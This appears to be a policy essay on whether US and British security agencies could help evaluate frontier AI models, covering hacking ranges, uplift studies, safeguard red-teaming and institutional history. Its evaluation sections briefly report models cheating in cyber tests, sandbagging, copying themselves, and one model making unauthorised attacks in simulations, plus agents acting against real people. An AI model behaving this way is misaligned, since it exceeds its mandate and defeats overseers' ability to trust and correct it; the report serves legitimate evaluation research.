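# Using national security agencies' technical staff to evaluate AI models

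## What is AI model evaluation, and which security agencies could do it?

AI model evaluation is the structured testing of what an AI model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards work. The companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) evaluate their own products. The American and British governments also want their own results, preferably from pre-deployment testing, which takes place before a company releases a model. Otherwise, officials have to rely on the company's word about whether a new model could help someone break into a hospital's network or make a nerve agent.

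A government that wants its own results needs testers, and many of the people who know frontier models best have worked for the companies that make them. Britain's civilian testing body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), has hired some of these people. Its chief technology officer came from OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Such recruits are expensive because the companies can pay more than any civil service. Hiring them also raises doubts about independence. An evaluator with friends or shares at a former employer may go easy on it, and even a scrupulous evaluator has to convince rival companies and the public that the evaluation was fair.

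The US government ran into the problem in April 2026, when the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to direct its civilian testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*, the Trump administration pushed him out after four days over his ties to Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a milder account from unnamed sources, in which the department chose Chris Fall as director while Burns was still onboarding. Fall resigned after three months. The Pentagon had effectively blacklisted Anthropic that February in a dispute over autonomous weapons and surveillance. If SAN is right about the reason, the objection to Burns may have had more to do with that dispute than with any fear that he would evaluate a former employer too leniently.

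Governments could get around this difficulty by using technical staff they already employ. Signals-intelligence agencies, cyber-defence agencies and defence laboratories employ people who break into computer systems or study weapons. Many of them have already passed a background investigation and hold a clearance, the official permission to see classified information. The main candidates in the United States are the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). In Britain they are GCHQ, the signals-intelligence and cyber agency; its defensive arm, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC); and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl).

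In autumn 2026, after President Trump issued an executive order that renamed AI "super intelligence", CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the NSA's AI Security Center became the Super Intelligence Security Center. Dinner (2026), in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, described NASA's rush to comply with the order. The older names are still more familiar. CAISI had already changed its name in June 2025, from the US AI Safety Institute. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and kept the initials AISI.

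### What evaluators measure

Evaluators look at a model's dangerous capabilities, the strength of its safeguards and how the model itself behaves. A reassuring result on one gives no assurance about the others.

A dangerous capability is something harmful that a model could do, or help a person do, if nothing stopped it. Hacking is the usual example. To test for it, evaluators hide a short string of text, the "flag", inside a target computer system, give the model a set of tools and tell it to break in and retrieve the string. Scoring is automatic, because the model either returns the flag or doesn't. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that the institute uses this format extensively, partly because its staff can make the tasks as long and as hard as they like.

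Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. One way to test them is red-teaming, in which a tester acts as an adversary trying to misuse or break the system. For example, a chemist might ask a model how to make a nerve agent. If it refuses, the chemist might try again by presenting the request as fiction or splitting it into innocent-looking questions, and record how much work it takes to get an answer.

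Behaviour means what the model does when nobody asks it for anything harmful. Evaluators might give it a routine programming job, leave an administrator's password within reach, and watch whether it uses the password without permission. AISI's research on behaviour includes whether models can copy themselves, manipulate people or evade control. Bad behaviour can also distort the results of a capability test. For example, a model that passes a hacking test by looking up the answer has not shown any hacking skill. CAISI has published research on models that cheat in evaluations.

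The methods differ a good deal in cost. In the cheaper ones, software puts hundreds of questions to the model, and a second model grades the answers against a marking scheme that experts wrote. Uplift studies, which measure how much more a person can achieve with a model than without it, are among the expensive ones. Researchers set two groups the same task, give one group the model and the other only existing tools such as internet search, and compare the results. The task is hard to design because it has to resemble the dangerous one closely enough to be informative without being dangerous itself. Practice for these studies is unsettled. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) was a draft on which CAISI was still asking for public comment in late November.

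Time is also short, because a company with a finished model wants to launch it. AISI's answer was to test in tiers, a scheme it described as an ideal it was working towards. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If they find something worrying, staff spend another week or two testing by hand. A serious jump in ability leads to full expert red-teaming and perhaps an uplift study, which take several weeks. Nobody yet knows how often the quick tests miss something that the slow ones would catch, and AISI judged the science too young for any evaluator to certify a model as safe.

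Much of the skill in evaluation lies in elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. Evaluators rewrite the prompts, adjust the model's settings, train it further on similar tasks, remove its safeguards, or build software around it that lets it use files and the internet. If elicitation is weak, evaluators can't tell whether a model that fails is unable to do the task. AISI admitted to having "a long way to go" before it could claim to elicit as much ability as a determined attacker would. Tuning a model on the same tasks used to score it makes the result too high, so AISI uses separate tasks for tuning and scoring. A career spent breaking into foreign networks teaches a person what a good attack looks like, but not the machine-learning skills, such as fine-tuning, that make up most of this work.

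### Evaluating a model, securing it and using it

Security agencies do several kinds of work with frontier models that are easily confused. In an evaluation, the agency tests the model itself and produces a judgement about it. Securing an AI system means protecting it from other people, such as by stopping a foreign service from stealing the model or inserting corrupted examples into its training data. An agency can also use a model as a tool to test government networks for weaknesses before an enemy finds them.

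The same engineer could do all of this in one month, but the results don't substitute for one another. Suppose a model finds a security flaw in a ministry's email server. The ministry learns that it must patch the server, but it learns much less about the model, because nobody has checked whether an older model, or a competent person with ordinary tools, would have found the same flaw.

The NSA uses frontier models as well as testing them, and news reports about it can concern either. *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (Axios, 2026) reported that the agency was using the Mythos model in April. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that some of its staff lost access to a later version in June. Neither report is evidence that the NSA was evaluating anything. By August, it was taking a key role in the government's new voluntary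 testing programme and its deputy director wanted access to "all" models, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). An agency could want that access for testing, for protecting the models or for its own operations.

### The NSA and CISA

The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, has two core missions. One is signals intelligence, the collection of foreign communications and other electronic signals. The other is cybersecurity for the defence industry and for "national security systems", broadly the government's classified and military networks. Lieutenant General Joshua Rudd, then the nominee to lead the agency, described both missions in his answers to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Additional Prehearing Questions for Lieutenant General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026). The NSA's director runs signals intelligence under the authority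 of the Director of National Intelligence and a Pentagon under secretary, and must keep the intelligence committees of Congress informed.

The NSA does offensive as well as defensive work. Its intelligence work includes getting into foreign systems, and its director also commands US Cyber Command, the separate military organisation that conducts cyber operations. Rudd defended this "dual hat" by saying the two missions are "inextricably linked".

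The NSA specializes in cryptography, and Rudd traced its work on AI back more than six decades, to pattern recognition in encrypted data. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people work in the compound at Fort Meade, Maryland, that houses the agency's headquarters. That figure includes military personnel, civilians and contractors in all kinds of jobs, so it doesn't show how many could test a language model.

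The NSA's AI Security Center is part of its cybersecurity directorate. According to the U.S. Army's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*, the Center's remit included "evaluation methodology", best practices and risk frameworks when General Paul Nakasone, then the agency's director, announced it in 2023. Congress later wrote the Center into law with narrower wording. A summary by ETO, a Georgetown University project that tracks AI legislation, lists giving guidance against "counter-artificial intelligence techniques" (ways of attacking AI systems) and promoting secure adoption. Senator Mark Warner, in a question to Rudd, also listed guidance against theft by foreign states and any further functions that the director considers appropriate. That last item leaves room for model evaluation, but none of the named duties amounts to it.

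The NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* web page is also mostly about security. The agency defines its subject there as protecting AI systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing", and from attack, theft and damage. The page does not indicate that the NSA tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. The agency's role in that testing comes from Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which gives tasks to the heads of both the NSA and CISA, as a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) notes.

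CISA is a civilian agency in the Department of Homeland Security, and its director answers to the Homeland Security secretary. Congress created it in 2018 to protect the networks of civilian federal agencies and to help the owners of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems, protect theirs. It can order civilian agencies to fix a flaw, but it mostly gives private companies advice. Its technical staff include vulnerability analysts, incident responders and red teams that break into an organisation's network at its request. CISA collects no foreign intelligence and mounts no attacks on adversaries. Its staff's strongest knowledge is of which old and badly maintained systems are in use in the country, which is useful for judging whether a model's hacking ability would matter outside a laboratory.

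### GCHQ, the NCSC and Dstl

GCHQ is the nearest British equivalent of the NSA. The Intelligence Services Act 1994 allows it to monitor and interfere with communications and equipment, and to advise on protecting information, in the interests of national security, the country's economic well-being and the fight against serious crime. Its director works under the authority of the Foreign Secretary. A committee of Parliament oversees the agency, and an independent commissioner reviews how it uses its intrusive powers. It employs mathematicians, software engineers and specialists in finding software flaws. Like the NSA, it does both defensive and offensive work. It runs the National Cyber Force, which carries out offensive operations, jointly with the Ministry of Defence.

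The NCSC, which opened in 2016, is the part of GCHQ that deals with the public. It advises companies and public bodies, helps them after serious attacks and publishes technical guidance, but it has no regulatory role. Because it is part of GCHQ, its staff can draw on secret intelligence about attackers. Its own job is defence, but its chief executive answers to the head of an agency that also carries out cyberattacks. In 2023 it published guidelines with CISA on building AI systems securely, but these did not cover evaluating models.

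Dstl is an executive agency of the Ministry of Defence that supplies science and technology for defence and security. Its chief executive answers to defence ministers. Most of its staff are scientists and engineers, and the best known of them work at Porton Down in Wiltshire on defence against chemical and biological weapons. Dstl is not an intelligence agency and runs no attacks of its own, though some of its people serve in the National Cyber Force. It would be useful to an evaluator because its expertise is broad. GCHQ's specialists can judge the quality of a model's attack code, but the government would turn to Dstl to assess a recipe involving a pathogen.

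### The civilian institutes

AISI and CAISI are intermediaries between these agencies and the companies. AISI is a research organisation inside Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with more than 100 technical staff and access to leading models before release. It has recruited from industry, but its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was previously GCHQ's chief AI officer. Axios reported that the NSA's British counterparts said they got access to Mythos through AISI.

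CAISI is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes CAISI's remit as making voluntary agreements with developers and leading "unclassified evaluations" of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. To get expertise it lacks, CAISI leads the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the NSA, CISA, the National Institutes of Health and ten Energy Department national laboratories among the founding members in November 2024. The members agreed to pool expertise and equipment and to run joint red-teaming exercises.

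CAISI is in a weak position to lead them. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reported that it had a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent director. Two former officials said in the story that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report there informally. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report of plans to transfer three of CAISI's senior people.

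CAISI's remit is also limited to unclassified testing, which leaves classified testing to other agencies. VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and personnel to red-team the top models. He gives no source for this, and the membership of TRAINS counts against it, because it includes the Energy Department's laboratories, which have far more expertise in nuclear weapons than the NSA. His claim is much more plausible for hacking and codebreaking.

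## What can security specialists add to an evaluation?

Skill in hacking or codebreaking matters a great deal at some stages of an evaluation and hardly at all at others. Evaluators choose a threat to test for, design tasks, get the model to show its ability, grade its output, and then judge what the result means for real attackers. A security specialist brings general expertise, such as an understanding of how intruders move through a network. A specialist with a clearance may also bring secrets, such as which power companies a foreign service is trying to get into. An agency can share its expertise much more freely than its secrets, so it matters which an evaluator needs.

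### From choosing a threat to judging a result

Evaluators start by working out who the attacker is, where that attacker gets stuck today, and which ability in a model would help. The AI Security Institute calls this risk modelling, and found that doing it in detail often requires highly sensitive information about attackers. Someone who has spent years cleaning up after ransomware gangs (criminals who lock a victim's files and demand payment) knows a lot about what slows the gangs down. Intelligence adds what gangs and foreign services keep secret, such as what they are trying to build and which skills they can't hire. NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* describes the centre's assessments as combining classified intelligence with industry, academic and public sources. In an assessment looking ahead to 2027, the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that AI tools would enable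 a wider range of states and other groups to break into systems. An evaluator who takes that judgement seriously will test how much a model helps a mediocre attacker, as well as whether it can match an elite one.

Security specialists' experience and the intelligence their agencies collect don't cover attackers who have yet to emerge. A bored teenager who could never write attack code, and whom no agency has on file, might use an AI agent to attack a hospital. Ministers also have to decide how much risk a country will accept before it restricts a model, because analysts' knowledge can't settle that question.

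Evaluators then have to turn the threat into a task that a model can attempt safely and that they can score. AISI began with public hacking puzzles, then moved on to building "cyber ranges", simulated networks for a model to attack. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the puzzles were too simple and unrealistic, and barely represented defenders' monitoring. People who have attacked or defended company networks know what a realistic one looks like, including the shortcuts that administrators take. Classified knowledge could add a target or technique that has never become public, but evaluators might then be typing it into a model that runs on its developer's computers.

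Test design is a separate skill that security work doesn't teach. If a task is too hard, every model scores zero and evaluators can't tell how close the models are to succeeding. The AI Security Institute suggested giving partial marks or splitting hard tasks into milestones.

Elicitation is mostly a job for machine-learning engineers. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes how staff spent two weeks improving the software and instructions around one leading model, which raised its success rate on a set of hacking tasks by nearly ten percentage points. Security knowledge helped, but the catalogue of common attack patterns that the new instructions drew on is public. Breaking safeguards is closer to a hacker's work, though the attacker manipulates language instead of a network. In the same report, an expert took ten minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological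 misuse, and over seven hours to do the same with a model released six months later. Evaluators also need a version of the model with its safeguards switched off, and if the model is closed, only the company that made it can supply one.

A model can cheat even when it is graded only on whether it finds a hidden string. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Someone who knows the target system is well placed to read the record of an attempt and tell a real break-in from a trick. When a second model grades open-ended answers against an expert's marking scheme, someone with statistical training has to check how well its marks agree with human ones. Classified knowledge matters mainly where the public literature is wrong or incomplete, so a marker without a clearance would mistake a good answer for a bad one.

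Evaluators also want to know how long each task would take a person. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute had timed human experts on over a third of its shorter hacking tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI had few human timings for those. Security agencies could help a good deal just by letting their staff attempt the tasks while being timed.

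The last step is to judge what a score means outside the laboratory. A security specialist can say how many real networks are as badly protected as the simulated one. Classified intelligence might show that a hostile service already has an easier way in, so the model would change little for it. Or it might show that the service has been stuck for years on exactly the step the model can do. Neither the specialist nor the intelligence can establish how quickly attackers will learn to use the model, or whether defenders will learn faster.

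### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sub-networks. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Models usually get ten attempts, and each attempt ends when the model has used 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cost of such an attempt at roughly $85 for two of Anthropic's Claude models.

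In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished six times out of ten, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 three times. That summer, the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer planned to let anyone download it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 finished once in ten attempts and averaged 17 steps. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the best two had finished six and seven times out of ten.

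Ten attempts is a small sample. With three successes, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%, so the difference between three successes and six could be luck. The average number of steps is more informative, because each attempt produces a number between 0 and 32 instead of a yes or no. An attacker may care less about such differences, since one success can be enough. A model with a 30% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in five independent attempts about 83% of the time.

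On a real network, however, the failed attempts might alert somebody. The Last Ones has no defenders watching, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI also built in the route to the takeover and gave the model its initial access. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in, and could not say how the model would do against good defences. The test may also have understated the model's ability, because Mythos Preview was still improving with more tokens when AISI stopped it.

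Specialists may also be able to explain why a model failed. In April, Mythos Preview could not finish AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", which is about the computers that control industrial equipment. The model got stuck on the ordinary IT sections, so its failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems. A month later, the newer version finished the range in three of ten attempts. AISI has warned that the point where a model stops doesn't show whether it lacked the hacking skill for that step or lost track of a long plan. Someone with experience of breaking into networks might be able to tell from the record of the attempt.

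AISI later built harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers the hardest of them, which has stronger security and no planted route. The two OpenAI models in the title got through it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Shanklin reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) that AISI had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer". Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives a longer time of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra's median run, at a cost of $168. According to Zorz, the NCSC had helped review the network's security architecture, and SpecterOps, an American security company, had helped build it. Even with their knowledge of network security, AISI overestimated how long it would be before a model got through.

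Zorz also lists weaknesses in the test. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. Automated protection was running but nobody was responding to it, and one standard Windows protection was off for technical reasons. The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on. A mistake in the set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, and the NCSC's help with the architecture evidently didn't prevent that mistake.

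The NCSC advised organisations on how to respond to the result, writing in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The Zero Energy test alone would not support advice that broad, because few organisations have a network like the simulated one. But the NCSC also helps victims of real attacks, so it has better grounds than AISI for judging how far a laboratory result applies to real networks.

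### Uplift in chemistry and biology

The models attacked these ranges without human help, so the results do not measure uplift, which is how much more often people succeed with the model than without it. Uplift is especially important in chemistry and biology, where a person usually has to do laboratory work.

AISI measured how much frontier models help people without expertise write a laboratory protocol for viral recovery, a procedure in virology. Some participants used the models, and others had only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times higher in the group with models (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9), so chance is an unlikely explanation.

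Odds are different from a success rate. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would have been 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of 1.175, or a success rate of about 54% with the model. If only 5% of the internet group had succeeded, the same ratio would mean a success rate of about 20% with the model. An official deciding how much to worry needs both success rates as well as the ratio.

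Judging a written protocol feasible also does not show that people can carry it out. AISI scores protocols written by models out of ten, treats a score below five as a sign that something essential is missing, and has checked some of the protocols in a laboratory. It also reported that novices with access to a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The second finding is weaker evidence, because the most motivated novices may have used the model more and been more likely to succeed anyway.

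Classified knowledge of real weapons programmes could change which tasks evaluators choose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that making a weapon involves two steps. Beginners complete the first step 60% of the time and the second step 2% of the time, so 1.2% of them complete both. A model that raises the first rate to 90% lifts the total only to 1.8%, while one that raises the second rate to 10% lifts it to 6%. Evaluators who test the wrong step could therefore run an excellent trial and still badly misjudge the danger.

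The open literature is a poor guide to which steps in making a weapon matter, because scientists mostly publish what worked, and they were not trying to make weapons. Files on past state programmes and terrorist plots may record where people who were trying got stuck. A Dstl scientist who had read such files might advise evaluators to replace an alarming task with a mundane one that held up past attempts.

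The same files could change the thresholds at which a government or company acts on a test result. A small improvement at the step where real programmes failed might justify restricting a model, even if a large improvement at another step might not. However, state programmes had laboratories and trained staff. Much of the worry about AI models concerns amateurs who have neither and may get stuck at a different step.

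### Can evaluators do without clearances?

Some influential work has used no classified information. One example is a red-team study of biological attacks that RAND, an American research organisation, published in January 2024. Small teams planned a fictional attack, some using only the internet and others also using a language model. Experts scored how viable the plans were and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups.

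RAND's finding applied to the models of 2023 and is now out of date. By the end of 2025, AISI had the viral-recovery result, and every frontier model it tested gave better advice than PhD-level experts on experiments that had gone wrong. RAND's teams planned whole attacks, whereas AISI's participants wrote a single protocol, so the results do not strictly contradict each other. But a trial like AISI's does not require a clearance either. The evaluators need participants, a fair way to divide them into groups, and virologists to mark the work.

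Private companies also test models' hacking ability. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests the company ran with OpenAI, including 226 challenges based on real systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, though neither solved any in the hardest category. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*, a sales page, quotes AISI thanking the firm for its expertise in "designing and building" the ranges behind AISI's research on multi-step attacks. Governments can evidently buy some of this skill from companies instead of going to a security agency.

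Evaluators can design tasks, elicit a model's ability and grade the results without a security clearance, so the claim that they must have one is too strong. A clearance is easier to justify when they are choosing the threat or judging what a result means, though one cleared adviser may be enough for a whole team. A Dstl scientist, for example, could recommend one task over another without giving the reason, if colleagues trusted the advice. Still, published studies can't show how much the classified information that uncleared evaluators lack matters, because a trial that tested the wrong step would look just as rigorous in print.

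### Which risks the agencies know

The agencies know most about hacking, which they collectively see from both the attacker's and the victim's side. Their knowledge of weapons is much less even. An evaluator with a question about pathogens or nuclear weapons would do better to ask Dstl or the Energy Department's laboratories than GCHQ or the NSA.

Loss of control is a newer subject for all of them. It means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people running it and they can't stop it. AISI tests for abilities a model would need to do this. In its tests of whether models can copy themselves to other computers, success rates rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Models could also sometimes deliberately do badly on a test when told to, which evaluators call sandbagging. At that time AISI had no evidence of models trying either without being asked.

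By September 2026, AISI had evidence of other misconduct. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model, told only to complete a cyber evaluation, also carried out unauthorised attacks in the simulations, and did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models. A GCHQ officer could recognise the attacks and judge how serious they would have been in the real world, but working out why the model made them, and whether different training would stop it, is a machine-learning problem.

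Security specialists know how to contain something that might misbehave. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the NCSC supported the institute's work to tighten its security after AI agents in one of its tests took action against real people. The agencies also have long experience of insiders who abuse the access their jobs give them. Some of the precautions against insiders also apply to AI agents, such as limiting what each agent can reach and recording what it does.

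Security specialists have less relevant experience with persuasion. In December 2025 AISI described large experiments, published in *Science*, on how conversational AI persuades people. This is work for psychologists and statisticians, as is AISI's research on whether people become emotionally dependent on chatbots. An intelligence agency may be able to identify a foreign propaganda campaign and who is paying for it, but that is little help in determining whether talking to a chatbot changes anyone's vote. The agencies would also have trouble running the experiments themselves, because few people would volunteer for a GCHQ study that tried to change their political opinions.

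## How has Britain drawn on GCHQ, the NCSC and Dstl?

Britain gave the job of testing frontier models to a civilian body, with the security agencies advising and helping it. The body began in 2023 as a taskforce in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and became the AI Safety Institute that November, when Britain hosted an international AI summit at Bletchley Park. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) argued that a neutral third party had to develop the evaluations, because AI companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework".

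When the technology investor Ian Hogarth arrived as the Taskforce's chair in June 2023, DSIT employed one frontier AI researcher, who had three years' experience. Eleven weeks later, the Taskforce's researchers had more than 50 years' experience between them. Hogarth's partial list of where they came from included DeepMind, Microsoft and the nonprofit Redwood Research, but no security agency.

GCHQ was involved through the advisory board. Three of the board's first seven members were national security officials: Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the government's chief scientific adviser for national security. The other members included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano. Keast-Butler and Collins were still on the board in May 2024, when the institute had more than 30 technical researchers, according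 to AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024). Keast-Butler's seat allowed her to direct the institute's attention to the threats that worried GCHQ. It didn't involve GCHQ engineers in testing, and neither progress report gives an example of the board's advice.

The Taskforce went outside government for hands-on security work. It partnered with Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity company, on hacking. Heidy Khlaaf, who had led the safety evaluation of the code-writing model Codex at OpenAI, ran the company's side of the project. The Taskforce also worked with researchers at RAND and with ARC Evals, a nonprofit that had already tested whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's models could copy themselves.

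### From "safety" to "security"

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the institute on 14 February 2025. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks "with security implications". His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. A new criminal misuse team would do research with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

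Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not they can be downloaded. He said in the speech announcing the change, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, that the government could not discuss the test results publicly but would share them with allies.

Security was central to the institute's testing well before the new name. Its first technical results, published in May 2024, covered hacking, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and models acting on their own. The government's October 2023 analysis of AI risks also included an assessment by the intelligence agencies. Kyle's announcement therefore had more effect on which subjects the institute would exclude than on which dangerous abilities it tested for.

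### Who has moved between GCHQ and AISI?

In September 2025, Adam Beaumont, GCHQ's former chief AI officer, became AISI's interim director. He replaced Oliver Ilott, a civil servant who had come to the Taskforce from Downing Street. The government did not announce the move at the time. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* first reported it the following month, and AISI confirmed it only after the publication asked.

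Beaumont had worked in government since 2007. According to the UK government's official biography, *Adam Beaumont*, he had led an AI research lab and managed crises during major terrorist incidents. At GCHQ he oversaw efforts to understand AI threats and to speed up the intelligence community's use of AI. He therefore came to AISI with experience of managing technical staff and of dealing with the officials who would have to act on its findings.

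It is hard to tell how much difference he made. Transformer expected his appointment to strengthen AISI's ties with the intelligence agencies. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) described exercises and briefings with "national security partners" to help officials plan for more capable models and respond faster in a crisis. This was useful preparation, but not model evaluation. AISI and the NCSC also published joint research on 2 September 2025, the month he joined, so they had been working together before he could have had much influence.

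He stayed for less than a year. In August 2026, UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* reported that he was returning to a previous position at GCHQ. AISI thanked him for guiding it through "rapid growth".

His successor, Henry de Zoete, came from politics and technology. Trendall (2026) reports in *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* that de Zoete advised the Conservative minister Michael Gove and was digital director of Vote Leave, the campaign to take Britain out of the European Union. He also founded a start-up that helped people with their household bills. He then advised the prime minister on AI until July 2024 and led the work to set up the institute, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*.

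Nate Burnikell, the new chief strategy officer, had joined the institute before it had its name. The UK government's *Nate Burnikell* describes him as the Taskforce's head of safety and later the leader of AISI's technical research and evaluation teams. After Beaumont left, AISI was again led by people who had helped create it.

The government broke up DSIT in July 2026 and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* lists the institute alongside AI strategy and the civil service's own use of AI. AISI remained a civilian body, outside GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence.

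Little is public about staff below the level of director. AISI says that its policy, operations and strategy teams include people from the national security community, but that its technical staff come from "leading industry, academic and nonprofit labs". That account gives no numbers and does not mention secondments (temporary postings) from GCHQ, the NCSC or Dstl. The early progress reports mention secondments, but from elsewhere. In 2023, the two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, joined the Taskforce on secondment to help it design social evaluations. In 2024, the British and Canadian governments agreed to create routes for secondments between their institutes.

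Technical staff from GCHQ may well have worked at AISI unannounced. GCHQ is secretive about its employees, and even an NCSC technical director interviewed by a computing society's magazine appeared only as "Kate". But the public evidence amounts to one senior official who went to AISI and came back, which isn't enough to show that Britain has staffed its evaluations from its intelligence agencies.

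### What does the NCSC do, and what does AISI do?

Kate, the NCSC's technical director for research on the security of AI, told Powell in *Securing the age of AI* that government responsibility for AI safety testing "largely sits with" AISI. The NCSC works with AISI where testing overlaps with its own role as the national technical authority for cybersecurity. Her examples were models that are good at hacking and the strength of models' safeguards.

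The two bodies also have different audiences. AISI gives its findings to developers and officials, while the NCSC has to advise organisations such as hospitals and water companies on what to do about them. When Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, warned businesses about AI-assisted attacks in April 2026, she pointed to AISI for its understanding of frontier models and to the NCSC for practical guidance, Computer Weekly reported.

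Some of their joint work has been about safeguards. Software companies have long had procedures for outsiders to report security flaws privately, so that the companies can fix them before criminals find out. In research published in September 2025, AISI and the NCSC explored how far such procedures could help with AI models. The comparison is useful but limited. A programmer can often fix a software flaw by changing a few lines of code and then check that the attack no longer works. A trick that gets a model to answer harmful questions may still work after a small change of wording, so a developer can't be nearly as sure that the problem is fixed.

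In spring 2026, AISI and the NCSC wrote about how defenders could use frontier models. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* summarises the advice, which the NCSC published on its own website. Organisations could use AI to make their systems harder to attack, to detect and investigate intrusions, and to automate part of the response. AISI presented the advice as the defensive counterpart to its research on AI attacks. The advice is part of the NCSC's ordinary job of helping organisations protect themselves and doesn't evaluate any model, although AISI's tests gave the people who wrote it a better idea of what models could do.

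The NCSC's direct role in evaluation has been a supporting one. As described earlier, it helped AISI with the institute's harder simulated networks and with the security of the institute's own tests.

Kate was also wary of relying too much on tests. She told Powell that test environments always differ from real ones and that it's unrealistic to test everything a model might do. She thought this uncertainty strengthened the case for building systems that limit the damage when something fails. That is a natural view for a defender, but an organisation can limit damage only on a network it controls, which doesn't stop a criminal from using the same model elsewhere.

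### Who decides when a model is too dangerous?

AISI measures dangerous abilities, but other parts of government decide how much danger is acceptable, at least for weapons. In January 2026, the government was asked in Parliament whether it had defined a threshold of dangerous capability, including for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, that would trigger action. Narayan (2026), the minister responsible for AISI, replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the Home Office, the Foreign Office, the Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Defence managed those risks between them, including defining thresholds. He said that DSIT did not set thresholds for other departments' risks, and that AISI's role was to study what models could do and advise on technical measures.

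There are good reasons for this arrangement. The Ministry of Defence has Dstl's weapons scientists, and the Home Office is responsible for counter-terrorism. According to Narayan, DSIT's job included promoting the uptake of AI, so it would have been awkward for the department to judge when a model had become too dangerous to release.

The arrangement could also be slow. Suppose AISI finds that a new model doubles the number of novices who can complete a difficult step in growing a pathogen. AISI can report the result and suggest better safeguards, but someone in one of four departments has to decide whether doubling is too much. If the departments haven't settled that in advance, they will have to argue about it while the developer waits to launch.

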